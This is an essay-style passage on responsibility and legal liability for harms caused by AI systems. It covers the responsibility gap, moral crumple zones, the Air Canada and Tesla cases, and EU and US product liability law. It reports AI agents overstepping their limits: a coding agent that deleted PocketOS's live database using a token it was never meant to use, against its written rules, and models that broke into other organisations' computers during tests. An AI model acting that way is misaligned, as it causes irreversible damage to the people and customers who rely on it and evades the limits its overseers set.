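*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) makes the best-known argument that nobody may be to blame. It starts from the ordinary rule that the operator is responsible for the consequences if a machine works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine has a flaw. For example, someone who burns down their own house with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case its maker is. The rule is fair because operators can learn from the manual what the machine will do, which gives them control over it.

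Matthias argues that learning machines break this rule:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know the relevant facts and have enough control over it.
2. The programmer of a learning machine does not write its behaviour line by line, and cannot inspect what it has learned as one can inspect ordinary code.
3. A machine that goes on learning in use acquires new behaviour from its surroundings. It learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable.
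4. Operators often cannot supervise the machine, because it is too fast, has information they lack, or works where no expert is available.
5. For a growing class of machine actions, therefore, neither the manufacturer nor the operator has enough control to be responsible.
6. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

Matthias describes a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting at great financial cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own program since leaving the factory. In such cases, society has to choose between blaming people unjustly and accepting that nobody is responsible for the harm, unless it finds a new way to assign responsibility.

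The third premise fits today's language models only loosely. Most are trained before release and keep the same weights afterwards, although their behaviour still depends on the files and messages they read. The second premise fits them very well, and the fourth has become more important as agents take hundreds of actions a day.

### The problem of many hands

Long before machines could learn, philosophers and political scientists described the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a result that each person's share seems too small to blame them for. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) point out in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that a bureaucracy can produce this problem without AI. A self-driving car adds more contributors: a driver, a carmaker, software companies, the drivers whose data trained the system, and the agencies that license people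 and regulate traffic.

Someone who contributed only a little to a harm can still bear much of the blame. One commuter who stops driving makes almost no difference to a city's air, so "it would have happened anyway" is a fairly good excuse for the smog, but the same excuse is poor for the Tempe crash, which a second operator or a working emergency brake might well have prevented. When several decisions were each necessary for a harm, each person who made one could have prevented the whole harm. The problem of many hands is therefore most serious for structural risks, which no single person could have prevented by acting differently, and it excuses much less in an ordinary system accident.

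### Foresight and negligence

A common reply to Matthias is that someone can be responsible for an earlier decision to sell or use the machine. Perhaps nobody foresaw what the lift would do that afternoon, but the manufacturer knew when selling it that it would sometimes behave unexpectedly. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a manager who puts a car on public roads knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough. The manager is to blame for that decision even if the crash surprises everyone. They think blaming the engineers, who have less say in whether the car goes on the road, is more debatable.

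Matthias anticipates part of this reply. He concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he does not think statistics settle the question. Even if 97 per cent of lifts perform almost perfectly, a particular lift might not. He is right that an error rate does not predict a single error, but a hospital that knows the rate when it decides to use a tool can foresee that some patients will be harmed. This is Krueger's point about known side effects.

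Counting negligence as grounds for blame closes much of the gap, but not all of it. In the X-ray example, the new tool greatly reduced the clinic's errors but introduced 32 that the doctors would not have made without it. If the clinic had investigated the tool's weaknesses, told its doctors about them and found no better option, its decision to use the tool was reasonable, and it is hard to blame anyone for the 32 new errors. If the clinic never asked whether the tool did worse with children, it is to blame for at least some of those errors.

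### Gaps that may be harmless or welcome

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that society can accept the remaining harms for which nobody is culpable. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci summarise their view, bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and people accept that nobody is to blame. The same could be true of an AI system, as long as it reduces the total risk, minimises the risk to each person, and fails as rarely as the technology allows.

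Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but doubt that this test can identify them. People disagree about what counts as reasonable care for an AI system, while builders have a settled idea of it for a bridge. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also fear that the phrase "as rarely as the technology allows" leaves the decision to engineers. Courts once let the medical profession define acceptable practice in a similar way, but they have moved away from relying on expert opinion alone.

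The philosopher John Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), arguing that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Some choices, such as which of two patients gets the last intensive care bed, are tragic because every option does someone a serious wrong. Leaving such a choice to a machine could spare a person the burden of having made it. The argument has little force for most harms without a culprit, because they do not involve a tragic choice. In DeepMind's example of the worn transmission line, somebody only had to record the line's condition.

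### Accepting responsibility in advance

Another reply is that a person can agree beforehand to answer for a machine. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens propose that someone of high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does, as one of the duties of a prestigious office.

An agreement like this can create a duty to explain, apologise and compensate, but it is harder to see how signing it could make someone blameworthy for an event they could neither foresee nor stop. Similarly, a parent can take responsibility for a window their child broke by paying for it, even though the parent didn't break it.

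Software contracts make a similar arrangement, but the person who signs gives it much less thought. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) examined terms of service and found that they treat an agent's behaviour as an extension of the user's intent and hold the user responsible for the output, no matter how much the agent did by itself. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite result in a worked example, where the user's share of responsibility is negligible unless they authorised the action or knew of the risk from a disclosure. The second approach assigns blame more fairly, since nobody can meaningfully accept a risk they have never heard of.

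### Four gaps instead of one

Much of this disagreement arises because "responsible" can mean several things. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four gaps:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | An automated car crashes in a way that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain a decision to the people it affects | A doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis made with AI |
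| Public accountability | An official who can explain a public decision to citizens | A government agency relies on a private company's system that outsiders cannot examine |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | A manager sincerely believes that a product's side effects are not the company's concern |

A remedy for one gap can leave the others open. A fund can compensate patients for a wrong diagnosis without anyone explaining the error to them, and an owner can let anyone inspect an algorithm without becoming more careful.

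Santoni de Sio and Mecacci favour "meaningful human control", which has two conditions. First, the whole system, including the people in it, must respond to the reasons and values of the people who matter to its operation. Second, for each relevant action, at least one person in the chain from design to use must understand what the system can and cannot do, and know that others may rightly hold them to account for it. On an electricity grid, that person might be an engineer who knows that the AI has data only on recorded maintenance and has the power to keep it away from uninspected lines. The approach works best before an accident. If a line burns out and there was no such engineer, it is natural to ask next who switched the system on without one.

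### The moral crumple zone

People often blame someone even when nobody clearly deserves it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the person blamed to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human, who had only limited control over the technology.

Operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that were supplying cooling water, and headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator. The operators were misled because they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full.

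Elish finds the same pattern in the case of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Under the certification rules she describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so if the handover then goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed.

Not every operator ends up in this position. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses after technicians entered commands quickly, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the story became public after months of inquiry. The technicians also could detect the malfunction only through patients' reports of pain.

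The Tempe crash is a harder test. Within days, the police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the operator. Elish wrote before prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation. Uber faced no criminal charge.

The outcome fits Elish's prediction about who would bear the consequences. The operator still deserves some of the blame, because watching the road was her job and she could have done it. She had more control than the technicians who ran the Therac-25, and probably more than the operators at Three Mile Island, whose instruments misled them. But the blame was divided unfairly. Decades of research had shown that people monitor automation badly, so a careful company would have planned for a lapse like hers. Uber had instead removed safeguards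 against an inattentive operator.

### Workers who answer for an AI's decisions

Crumple zones can also form in ordinary office work, without a crash. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management who regularly used AI systems. The doctors used AI for support and made the final decisions themselves. In banking, an automated system approved or refused each loan, and the bankers had to tell the customer. Lee and colleagues call such a worker the "explainer-of-record".

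One loan officer described two friends in very similar situations, one accepted by the system and the other refused. He could only tell the customer that he did not know and was sorry. Others described bankruptcies that followed medical costs or natural disasters, and said the system gave them little way to take those circumstances into account. Lee and colleagues call this an accountability–authority asymmetry, because the worker still has to answer for the outcome but the power to decide it has moved to the system.

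The managerial cases suggest how this can encourage overreliance. A recruiting director said that departing from the AI's recommendation "feels like the decision that needs defending." In such an office, someone who follows a bad recommendation is safer than someone who overrides one and is wrong, so automation bias becomes a sensible way to protect one's career.

Sixteen interviews can't show how common any of this is. All the bankers had one kind of system and all the doctors another, so the study cannot separate the effect of the AI's role from that of the profession. The bankers also mostly describe what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call a gap in moral accountability. Being unable to give customers the explanation they wanted is unpleasant, but it is not the same as taking the blame for a disaster.

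A longer field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology supports the pattern. According to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), Anne-Sophie Mayer and two colleagues found that workers had to defend AI decisions they had not made. When workers could not keep learning from the people they dealt with, the duty to explain these decisions tended to become pressure to accept the AI's answer.

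Agents make responsibility harder to assign because they split one decision into many steps. SmarterArticles also describes a conceptual paper in the journal *Digital Society* on a "responsibility cascade", in which moral responsibility diminishes with each step of an agent's workflow. This is a version of the problem of many hands in which software carries out some of the steps. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) describes a related problem in programming teams, where a person formally approves agent-written code without really understanding it. Adding automatic checks can make this worse, because a reviewer who is short of time relies on the checks and looks less closely at the code.

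### A named owner for every agent

Many organisations hope to prevent this by putting one person in charge of each agent. In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of experts whether governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail. Of the 29 who responded, 72 per cent agreed that it will. Their article advised organisations to "name a human accountable for every decision", so that regulators, courts and boards have someone to hold responsible.

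SmarterArticles objects that this may only move the blame to the nearest employee, who approved a system they did not design and had little power to stop. The same article by the panel's organisers also recommends sharing responsibility among developers, deployers and the people who define an agent's task. But putting a name on a form is much easier than dividing responsibility in a way that works, so an organisation in a hurry may only name someone.

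The objection is strong when an owner has only the title, but weaker when the owner can refuse to deploy the agent, narrow its permissions and switch it off, and has the time to do these things well. Such an owner has real control and good reason to find out about the risks, so it would be fair to blame them for neglecting the job.

Even a powerful owner cannot answer for every decision. If an agent takes 500 actions a day and each takes a minute to review, the owner would need more than eight hours a day to review that one agent. *The Responsibility Vacuum* recommends assigning responsibility for batches of work or for the system as a whole. The owner would then answer for the agent's permissions, its backups and the rules for when it must ask before acting. One person can realistically understand all of these.

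### Who was to blame for the PocketOS deletion

The deletion of PocketOS's database shows how far these views differ in practice.

| View | Who is to blame for the deletion |
|---|---|
| Matthias's gap | Perhaps nobody, because no one chose or predicted the agent's use of that token |
| Foresight and negligence | Everyone who could have foreseen such an accident and cheaply reduced the risk |
| Acceptable gaps | Nobody, but only if everyone had taken reasonable precautions |
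| Responsibility in advance | PocketOS has to answer for it, if it knowingly accepted that risk |
| Moral crumple zone | Several parties, though the person who gave the agent its task is likely to get too much of the blame |
| Named owner | The owner, if the job included control over the agent's access |

Matthias and his critics disagree mainly about how precise foresight has to be. Nobody at PocketOS could have predicted exactly what the agent would do. But an agent made by Replit had deleted live data nine months earlier, so people in the industry could have known that something similar might happen, which is enough for negligence. Medsker and Virmani similarly argue that when a machine deletes a live system, people have chosen the machine's permissions, designed its training and authorised its use.

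On this view, Railway and PocketOS each bear a substantial share of the blame. Railway let programs delete data without confirmation or an undo period. PocketOS left a powerful token within the agent's reach and had no recent backup that it could restore by itself. Crane's ignorance of what the token could do is a partial excuse. Either company could probably have prevented most of the damage by making a different decision.

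Cursor, which made the tool, and Anthropic, which made the model, are harder to judge. Both sold a product in a field where agents were known to overreach, but so did their competitors, and most of the work such agents do causes no harm. Whether the two companies deserve blame depends on what precautions they could reasonably have added, which Simpson and Müller's test does not settle.

The person closest to the accident did not become a crumple zone for blame in the usual way, because he ran the company and published his own account of what happened. A junior engineer who had given the agent the same task might have had to explain the accident to an angry employer. Naming an owner would have helped only if that person had checked the token or the backups beforehand.

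None of these verdicts would have much helped the customers who came to collect their cars that Saturday. They needed to know what had happened to their bookings, and the only people there to ask were the rental desk staff, who had never heard of the agent.

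## Who is legally liable

People sometimes have to pay for harm they are hardly to blame for. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist, the employer normally has to compensate the cyclist, even if it trained and supervised the driver well. Civil courts have also long decided who bears the loss when a machine causes harm, without asking what the machine intended. The absence of malice is therefore not a major obstacle for someone injured by an AI system, who will usually have more difficulty proving their case.

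### What a victim has to prove

Negligence is carelessness that harms someone. The victim has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, did less than a reasonable person or company would have done, and so caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. Some American courts use Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula, under which omitting a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Nearly the same calculation applies to when an AI agent should ask before acting.

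In product liability, the victim sues the maker or seller of a defective product. They have to prove the defect, the harm and the link between the two, but they don't have to prove that anyone was careless. Strict liability in its pure form requires even less, because the defendant pays for any harm that an activity causes. Courts mostly reserve it for things like explosives and wild animals. (Lawyers often call product liability "strict" as well, although the need to prove a defect brings back many arguments about what was reasonable.)

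Suppose a child goes to the clinic that uses the X-ray tool, which reads 95 per cent of all X-rays correctly but only 70 per cent of children's. The tool misses a fracture, the doctor agrees with its reading, and the bone heals badly.

| Kind of claim | What the family must prove | Does it help the defendant that the tool worked as designed? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The clinic or provider was careless, for example by never checking how the tool did with children, and this caused the injury | Yes, because the family has to find a careless human decision |
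| Product liability | The tool was defective and the defect caused the injury | Only partly, because the design or the warnings can be the defect |
| Pure strict liability | The tool caused the injury | No |

### Defects without a malfunction

A product has a manufacturing defect if it differs from its design, as when a car leaves the factory with a cracked axle. A design defect affects every copy, and a product can have one even when it works exactly as its engineers intended.

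The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) describes the two tests Florida's courts use for design defects. Neither requires the product to have malfunctioned. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in its intended use or a reasonably foreseeable one. Under the risk-utility test, the victim must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and that the product isn't reasonably safe without it.

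The family could argue that the X-ray tool should have withheld its answer on children until the doctor had recorded an independent reading. They could also argue that the provider failed to warn the clinic, since an advertised accuracy of 95 per cent would be true but would hide the tool's weakness with children.

Many American courts expect a manufacturer to remove a danger if a reasonable change to the design would do so, even if the manual warns about it. This fits the experiments on overreliance, in which warnings changed people's behaviour only a little. But claimants need to show that a safer design was possible, which limits the claims they can win. Nobody knows how to build a chatbot that never invents anything, so a claimant would do better to argue that the chatbot should have linked its statements to sources.

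### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Often, several parties could have prevented the same accident. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law can reduce the total cost of accidents by placing liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

In an invented example, 1,000 companies use the same coding agent. Each has a 1 per cent chance per year that the agent will delete its live data, at a loss of €50,000. On average, that means ten deletions and €500,000 of losses a year. Any one of three precautions would prevent all the deletions.

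| Who acts | Precaution | Cost per year | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | It builds in a delay so that customers can undo any deletion | €100,000 | €400,000 |
| Deployers | Each company narrows the agent's permissions and keeps a separate backup, for €300 | €300,000 | €200,000 |
| Users | Ten engineers at each company each spend ten hours checking commands, at €50 an hour | €5 million | Minus €4.5 million |

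If the provider has to pay for deletions, it will spend €100,000 to avoid a bill of €500,000. If the users have to pay, the engineers at each company would have to do €5,000 worth of checking to avoid an expected loss of €500, so they would reasonably skip it and the ten deletions would continue.

The argument weakens if the precautions aren't equally effective. Suppose the provider's delay prevents only 80 per cent of the losses. An average company would still face an expected loss of €100 a year, which wouldn't justify spending €300 on its own precautions. But a company with €1 million of data at stake would face an expected loss of €2,000 and should take its own precautions too. Making the provider pay for all losses would remove that company's reason to take them. Courts partly deal with this by reducing the damages of victims who were careless.

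Judges also have to estimate these costs after an accident, relying on parties with a reason to exaggerate them. A small start-up may be the cheapest avoider and still go bankrupt before it pays anyone. Companies can also shift liability by contract. Terms of service for coding agents commonly make the user responsible for the output, which in this example leaves the loss with the party least able to prevent it. Outsiders have no chance to negotiate. The people who came to collect their rental cars, for example, had no contract with the maker of the agent that deleted their bookings.

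### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake came from a dispute with Air Canada over a few hundred dollars. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket date, even after travelling, but it linked to a page stating that they could not apply after travelling. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and the airline refused a refund.

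In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its website's chatbot. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also found that Moffatt didn't have to check one part of the website against another.

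The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate, although it heard almost nothing about how the chatbot worked or how the company had tested it. This comes close to making a company liable for any error its chatbot makes. Other companies may still avoid liability through their contract terms. Air Canada also relied on its terms, but lost on that point because it never produced them. The legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial, and expected many similar cases.

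### Google's summaries in Munich

The Regional Court of Munich reached a similar result in June 2026. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps. None of the sources the summaries cited made that connection, according to *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026). The court treated the false claims as Google's own statements and held the company directly liable.

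Google argued that users can check the sources and already know that AI makes mistakes. The court rejected both arguments, as *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) also reports. The victims were businesses that users had read about, so warning users would not have protected them. The ruling came from a regional court, and other German courts are free to disagree.

Courts have been much less forgiving of lawyers who file invented citations, and sanction them for not checking. The difference is reasonable because checking precedents is part of a lawyer's job, while an airline passenger has no similar duty.

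### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 miles per hour (100 km/h) and hit a parked car with two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

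McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45-mile-per-hour limit, while the car continued to steer as designed. He admitted that watching the road was his job. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records that the owner's manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers switch it on elsewhere, including on the road where McGee crashed. In three months, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He often pulled over, put the car in park and back into drive, and carried on. Tesla recorded this behaviour but did not significantly restrict his use of the feature.

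Before the trial, the judge dismissed the claims of a manufacturing defect in McGee's car and of negligent misrepresentation. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla* explains that the misrepresentation claim failed because Tesla owed the victims no direct duty that could support it. Moffatt was the airline's customer and could rely on what its chatbot said, but Benavides Leon and Angulo had bought nothing from Tesla. The jury therefore considered whether the design was defective and the warnings inadequate.

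In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. Insurance Journal (2026) reports compensation of $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. McGee had already settled.

The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce lists the case as pending. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked that court to throw out the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The cut would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million.

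The victims had argued that the car needed three more features: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. In its brief for Tesla, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce replies that none of these was standard in 2019 and that the braking feature could have made cars stop for hazards that weren't there. It adds that punishing a company for leaving out further safety features will discourage it from offering the first one. (The brief repeatedly speaks of the driver's "misuse", by which it means recklessness rather than malice.)

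The point about braking is sound, but letting drivers use Autopilot on that road is harder to defend. Tesla had already told them not to in the manual, and a block would have enforced that limit. Tesla's best argument may be about causation, because the victims' experts accepted that a block would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have looked down for his phone in any car.

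The case also shows that the easiest way to prevent a crash depends on how far back one looks. Nobody disputed that McGee was better placed than Tesla to avoid the collision in the last five seconds, but three months of recorded warnings had given the company much more time to act.

### Agents that overstep

No court seems to have decided who pays when an AI agent causes damage by going beyond a harmless instruction. The closest established law covers human agents, such as brokers and employees, who act for someone else (the principal).

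Agency law already allows for vague instructions. As *AI Agents and the Law* explains, a human agent has implied authority to do what they reasonably understand the task to require. If a principal asks for a document to go by overnight mail, the agent can choose the courier. If the principal sets a limit of $100 and the agent spends $150, the agent may have to pay the extra $50. That risk gives human agents a reason to ask first. An AI agent can't pay, so someone else has to cover the $50.

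Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue, in Heaton's summary, that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. This gives a third party who is harmed an obvious defendant, but it doesn't settle how the deployer and the provider should share the cost. In the PocketOS case, the deployer's own business suffered most of the damage, so holding deployers liable would have left that loss with the deployer.

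Chesterman (2026), in *They can book trips and manage work projects*, thinks that the law can deal with many of the mistakes AI agents make, and that the harder cases are those where delegation turns into a loss of control. That seems right for most everyday damage, since an agent that orders the wrong goods raises much the same legal questions as a careless human assistant.

### The EU's new rules on defective products

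The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that people use over the internet. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces still covers older products.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it, what it may learn after its release, and how other products that people are likely to use with it may affect it. A victim could therefore base a claim on foreseeable overreliance or on a dangerous combination of parts that each work properly. The manufacturer also remains liable for defects caused by its own updates.

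The directive makes proof easier in three ways:

- A victim with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence.
- The court must presume a defect if the company withholds that evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it.

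The company can rebut each presumption. The one about obvious malfunctions is of little use to someone harmed by a system that worked as designed, so the help with technical complexity will probably matter more in such cases.

A European who spent three weeks in hospital after taking a chatbot's advice about bromide would have suffered a kind of harm that the directive covers. It is less certain that bad advice counts as a product defect. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a reader had a toxic reaction after following an Austrian newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours. The newspaper should have said minutes. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the error was in the advice, not the physical newspaper. A chatbot's maker could claim the same protection. The victim would reply that the software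 produced the advice itself and didn't just carry someone else's words. The new directive excludes information as such but includes software, which leaves room for both arguments.

Much of the damage that agents do falls outside the directive. Only individuals can claim, not companies. They can't claim for property or data they use for work, or for financial loss, discrimination or invasion of privacy alone. A European company in PocketOS's position could not use the directive to recover its losses, and neither could customers who had lost only a day and the price of a hotel. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Manufacturers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states can remove this defence.

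The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states have to pass by 9 December 2026. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. Delays can be long; France adopted the 1985 directive about ten years late. In a country that misses the deadline, a victim generally can't rely on the directive against a private company, but courts have to interpret existing law in line with it where they can.

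### The abandoned AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have helped people harmed by negligent deployers as well as by manufacturers. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases would have presumed that a company's breach of duty had caused the AI's harmful output.

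The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October. Each of the 27 member states therefore still applies its own rules to negligence claims. If a hospital buys a sound tool and uses it carelessly, the new product rules do not make it easier for its patients to prove their claims.

### The position in the United States

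American liability law is mostly state law, and whether software counts as a product is unsettled. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, after a 14-year-old's suicide. The claim could cover the app's design but not the ideas its chatbots expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the claim. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would define AI systems as products in federal law.

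The Trump administration would rather rely on lawsuits than write new safety rules, but experts doubt that existing law covers agents that act beyond their instructions, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden, also wants the authorities to enforce existing law against dangerous AI products.

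At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" for as long as he is chairman (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*). He argued that when a tool does what someone told it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He also said that when companies had described a system as out of control, audit trails later showed that it had followed its instructions.

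This is a good answer to a company that blames its own software, and it matches the tribunal's answer to Air Canada. It fits the PocketOS deletion less well. Nobody told that agent to delete the live database, and as Brinsa points out, the agent broke its written rules while using access the company had given it. A court deciding who is liable in such a case would have to look at the agent's permissions as well as its instructions.

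Ferguson's remarks indicate how the FTC may use its power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices, but they aren't law either. In 2024, as a commissioner, he opposed a case against Rytr, whose AI could write fake reviews, because he did not think a provider was liable merely for selling a tool that others could abuse. On the same day, he supported a case against DoNotPay for deceiving customers about what its AI could do. His FTC is therefore most likely to help people who trusted a system too far because its maker had exaggerated its abilities. Individuals can't sue under the FTC Act.

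An FTC spokesperson has confirmed that the agency is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026). The investigation followed incidents in which the companies' models broke into other organisations' computers during tests. The main federal hacking law may not apply to such break-ins, because it requires a person to access a computer intentionally. If an agent breaks in to finish a harmless task, its user and its developer may not have intended the access. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that hacking laws are poorly suited to agents, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*.

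Under ordinary negligence law, carelessness is enough for liability. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may regard an agent's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable, and as evidence of poor safeguards, now that agents' overreach is well known.

### Strict liability for AI

Reasonable care will not prevent every accident, so Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability when agents cause harm. Under negligence, victims bear the risk that remains even when people are careful. Strict liability would shift that risk to the companies that profit from the agents, and victims would not have to find a careless decision inside a company they know little about.

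However, strict liability that applies only to AI errors can penalise a change that makes people safer. The X-ray tool cut the clinic's errors from 150 to 42 per 1,000 X-rays, but 32 of the 42 were new. Suppose that each error costs a patient €10,000, and that one in ten of the doctors' own errors was careless enough for the patient to claim successfully. Before it bought the tool, the clinic paid €150,000 per 1,000 X-rays, for 15 errors. If it were strictly liable for the new errors, it would pay €320,000 for those alone. A clinic that considered only its legal costs would therefore return the tool, even though its patients' total losses had fallen from €1.5 million to €420,000.

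Lawmakers could avoid this by applying strict liability to doctors' errors too, which would be a far larger reform, or by limiting strict liability to uses where an accident could be enormous. For those uses, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages even without malice or recklessness. A company that causes a catastrophe could never pay for all the harm, so he would have courts charge companies for that risk when they cause smaller, related accidents. The difficulty is estimating how close a small accident came to being a catastrophe.

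### Rules modelled on animals

Animals, like AI systems, act unpredictably and can't pay for the damage they cause. Under traditional common law, the keeper of a tiger is strictly liable for injuries it causes, meaning liable even without negligence, but the keeper of a dog is strictly liable only if they knew that particular dog was dangerous. Some writers would treat AI systems similarly. Keepers of dangerous kinds would be strictly liable, and liability for other kinds would depend on what the keeper knew.

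Comparing an agent to a dog usefully puts responsibility on whoever controls the system without treating the system as a person. But when one agent deletes data, it reveals a tendency that every copy may share, whereas a dog's bite reveals little about other dogs. If knowledge of one incident were enough for liability, then after the first few publicised deletions every deployer of a coding agent would be in the position of an owner whose dog has bitten before. The analogy also leaves out the provider, which can change an agent overnight for all its customers, while a breeder can't retrain a dog after selling it.

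### Compulsory insurance and compensation funds

Victims may get little compensation if the liable party can't pay, which is why most countries require drivers to have insurance. In 2020, the European Parliament recommended strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI, with compensation of up to €2 million for death or injury. The European Commission did not include these measures in its later proposals.

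Insurers can charge careless companies more, but they need data to do so, and shared models make the largest losses hard to cover. Suppose each of the 1,000 hospitals in the earlier example loses €1 million if its computer system fails. With separate systems, an insurer covering them all pays about €10 million a year and rarely more than €20 million. With one shared system, the average falls to €5 million a year, so premiums could be lower, but once in 200 years or so the insurer owes €1 billion at once. Some insurers prefer not to take such risks. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

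American nuclear law offers one way to deal with rare, huge losses. Each operator has to buy private insurance, and all operators contribute if an accident at any plant costs more than that insurance covers. The law caps their total liability, so victims or taxpayers may have to bear any losses above the cap.

A compensation fund pays victims without a lawsuit. Since 1974, New Zealand has compensated people for accidental injuries regardless of fault, and the United States taxes each vaccine dose to fund compensation for vaccine injuries. A similar fund for AI could help patients who can't afford years of litigation, though they would still have to show that an AI system contributed to their injury. A flat levy would charge careful and careless providers the same, so the fund would do little to prevent harm unless providers with worse safety records paid more.

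For ordinary injuries, making claims easier for victims to prove and providing insurance for companies seem more useful than a special rule for AI. Strict liability is easier to justify where one failure could hurt thousands of people, because companies can't otherwise be relied on to take the whole loss into account.

### Harms that nobody can take to court

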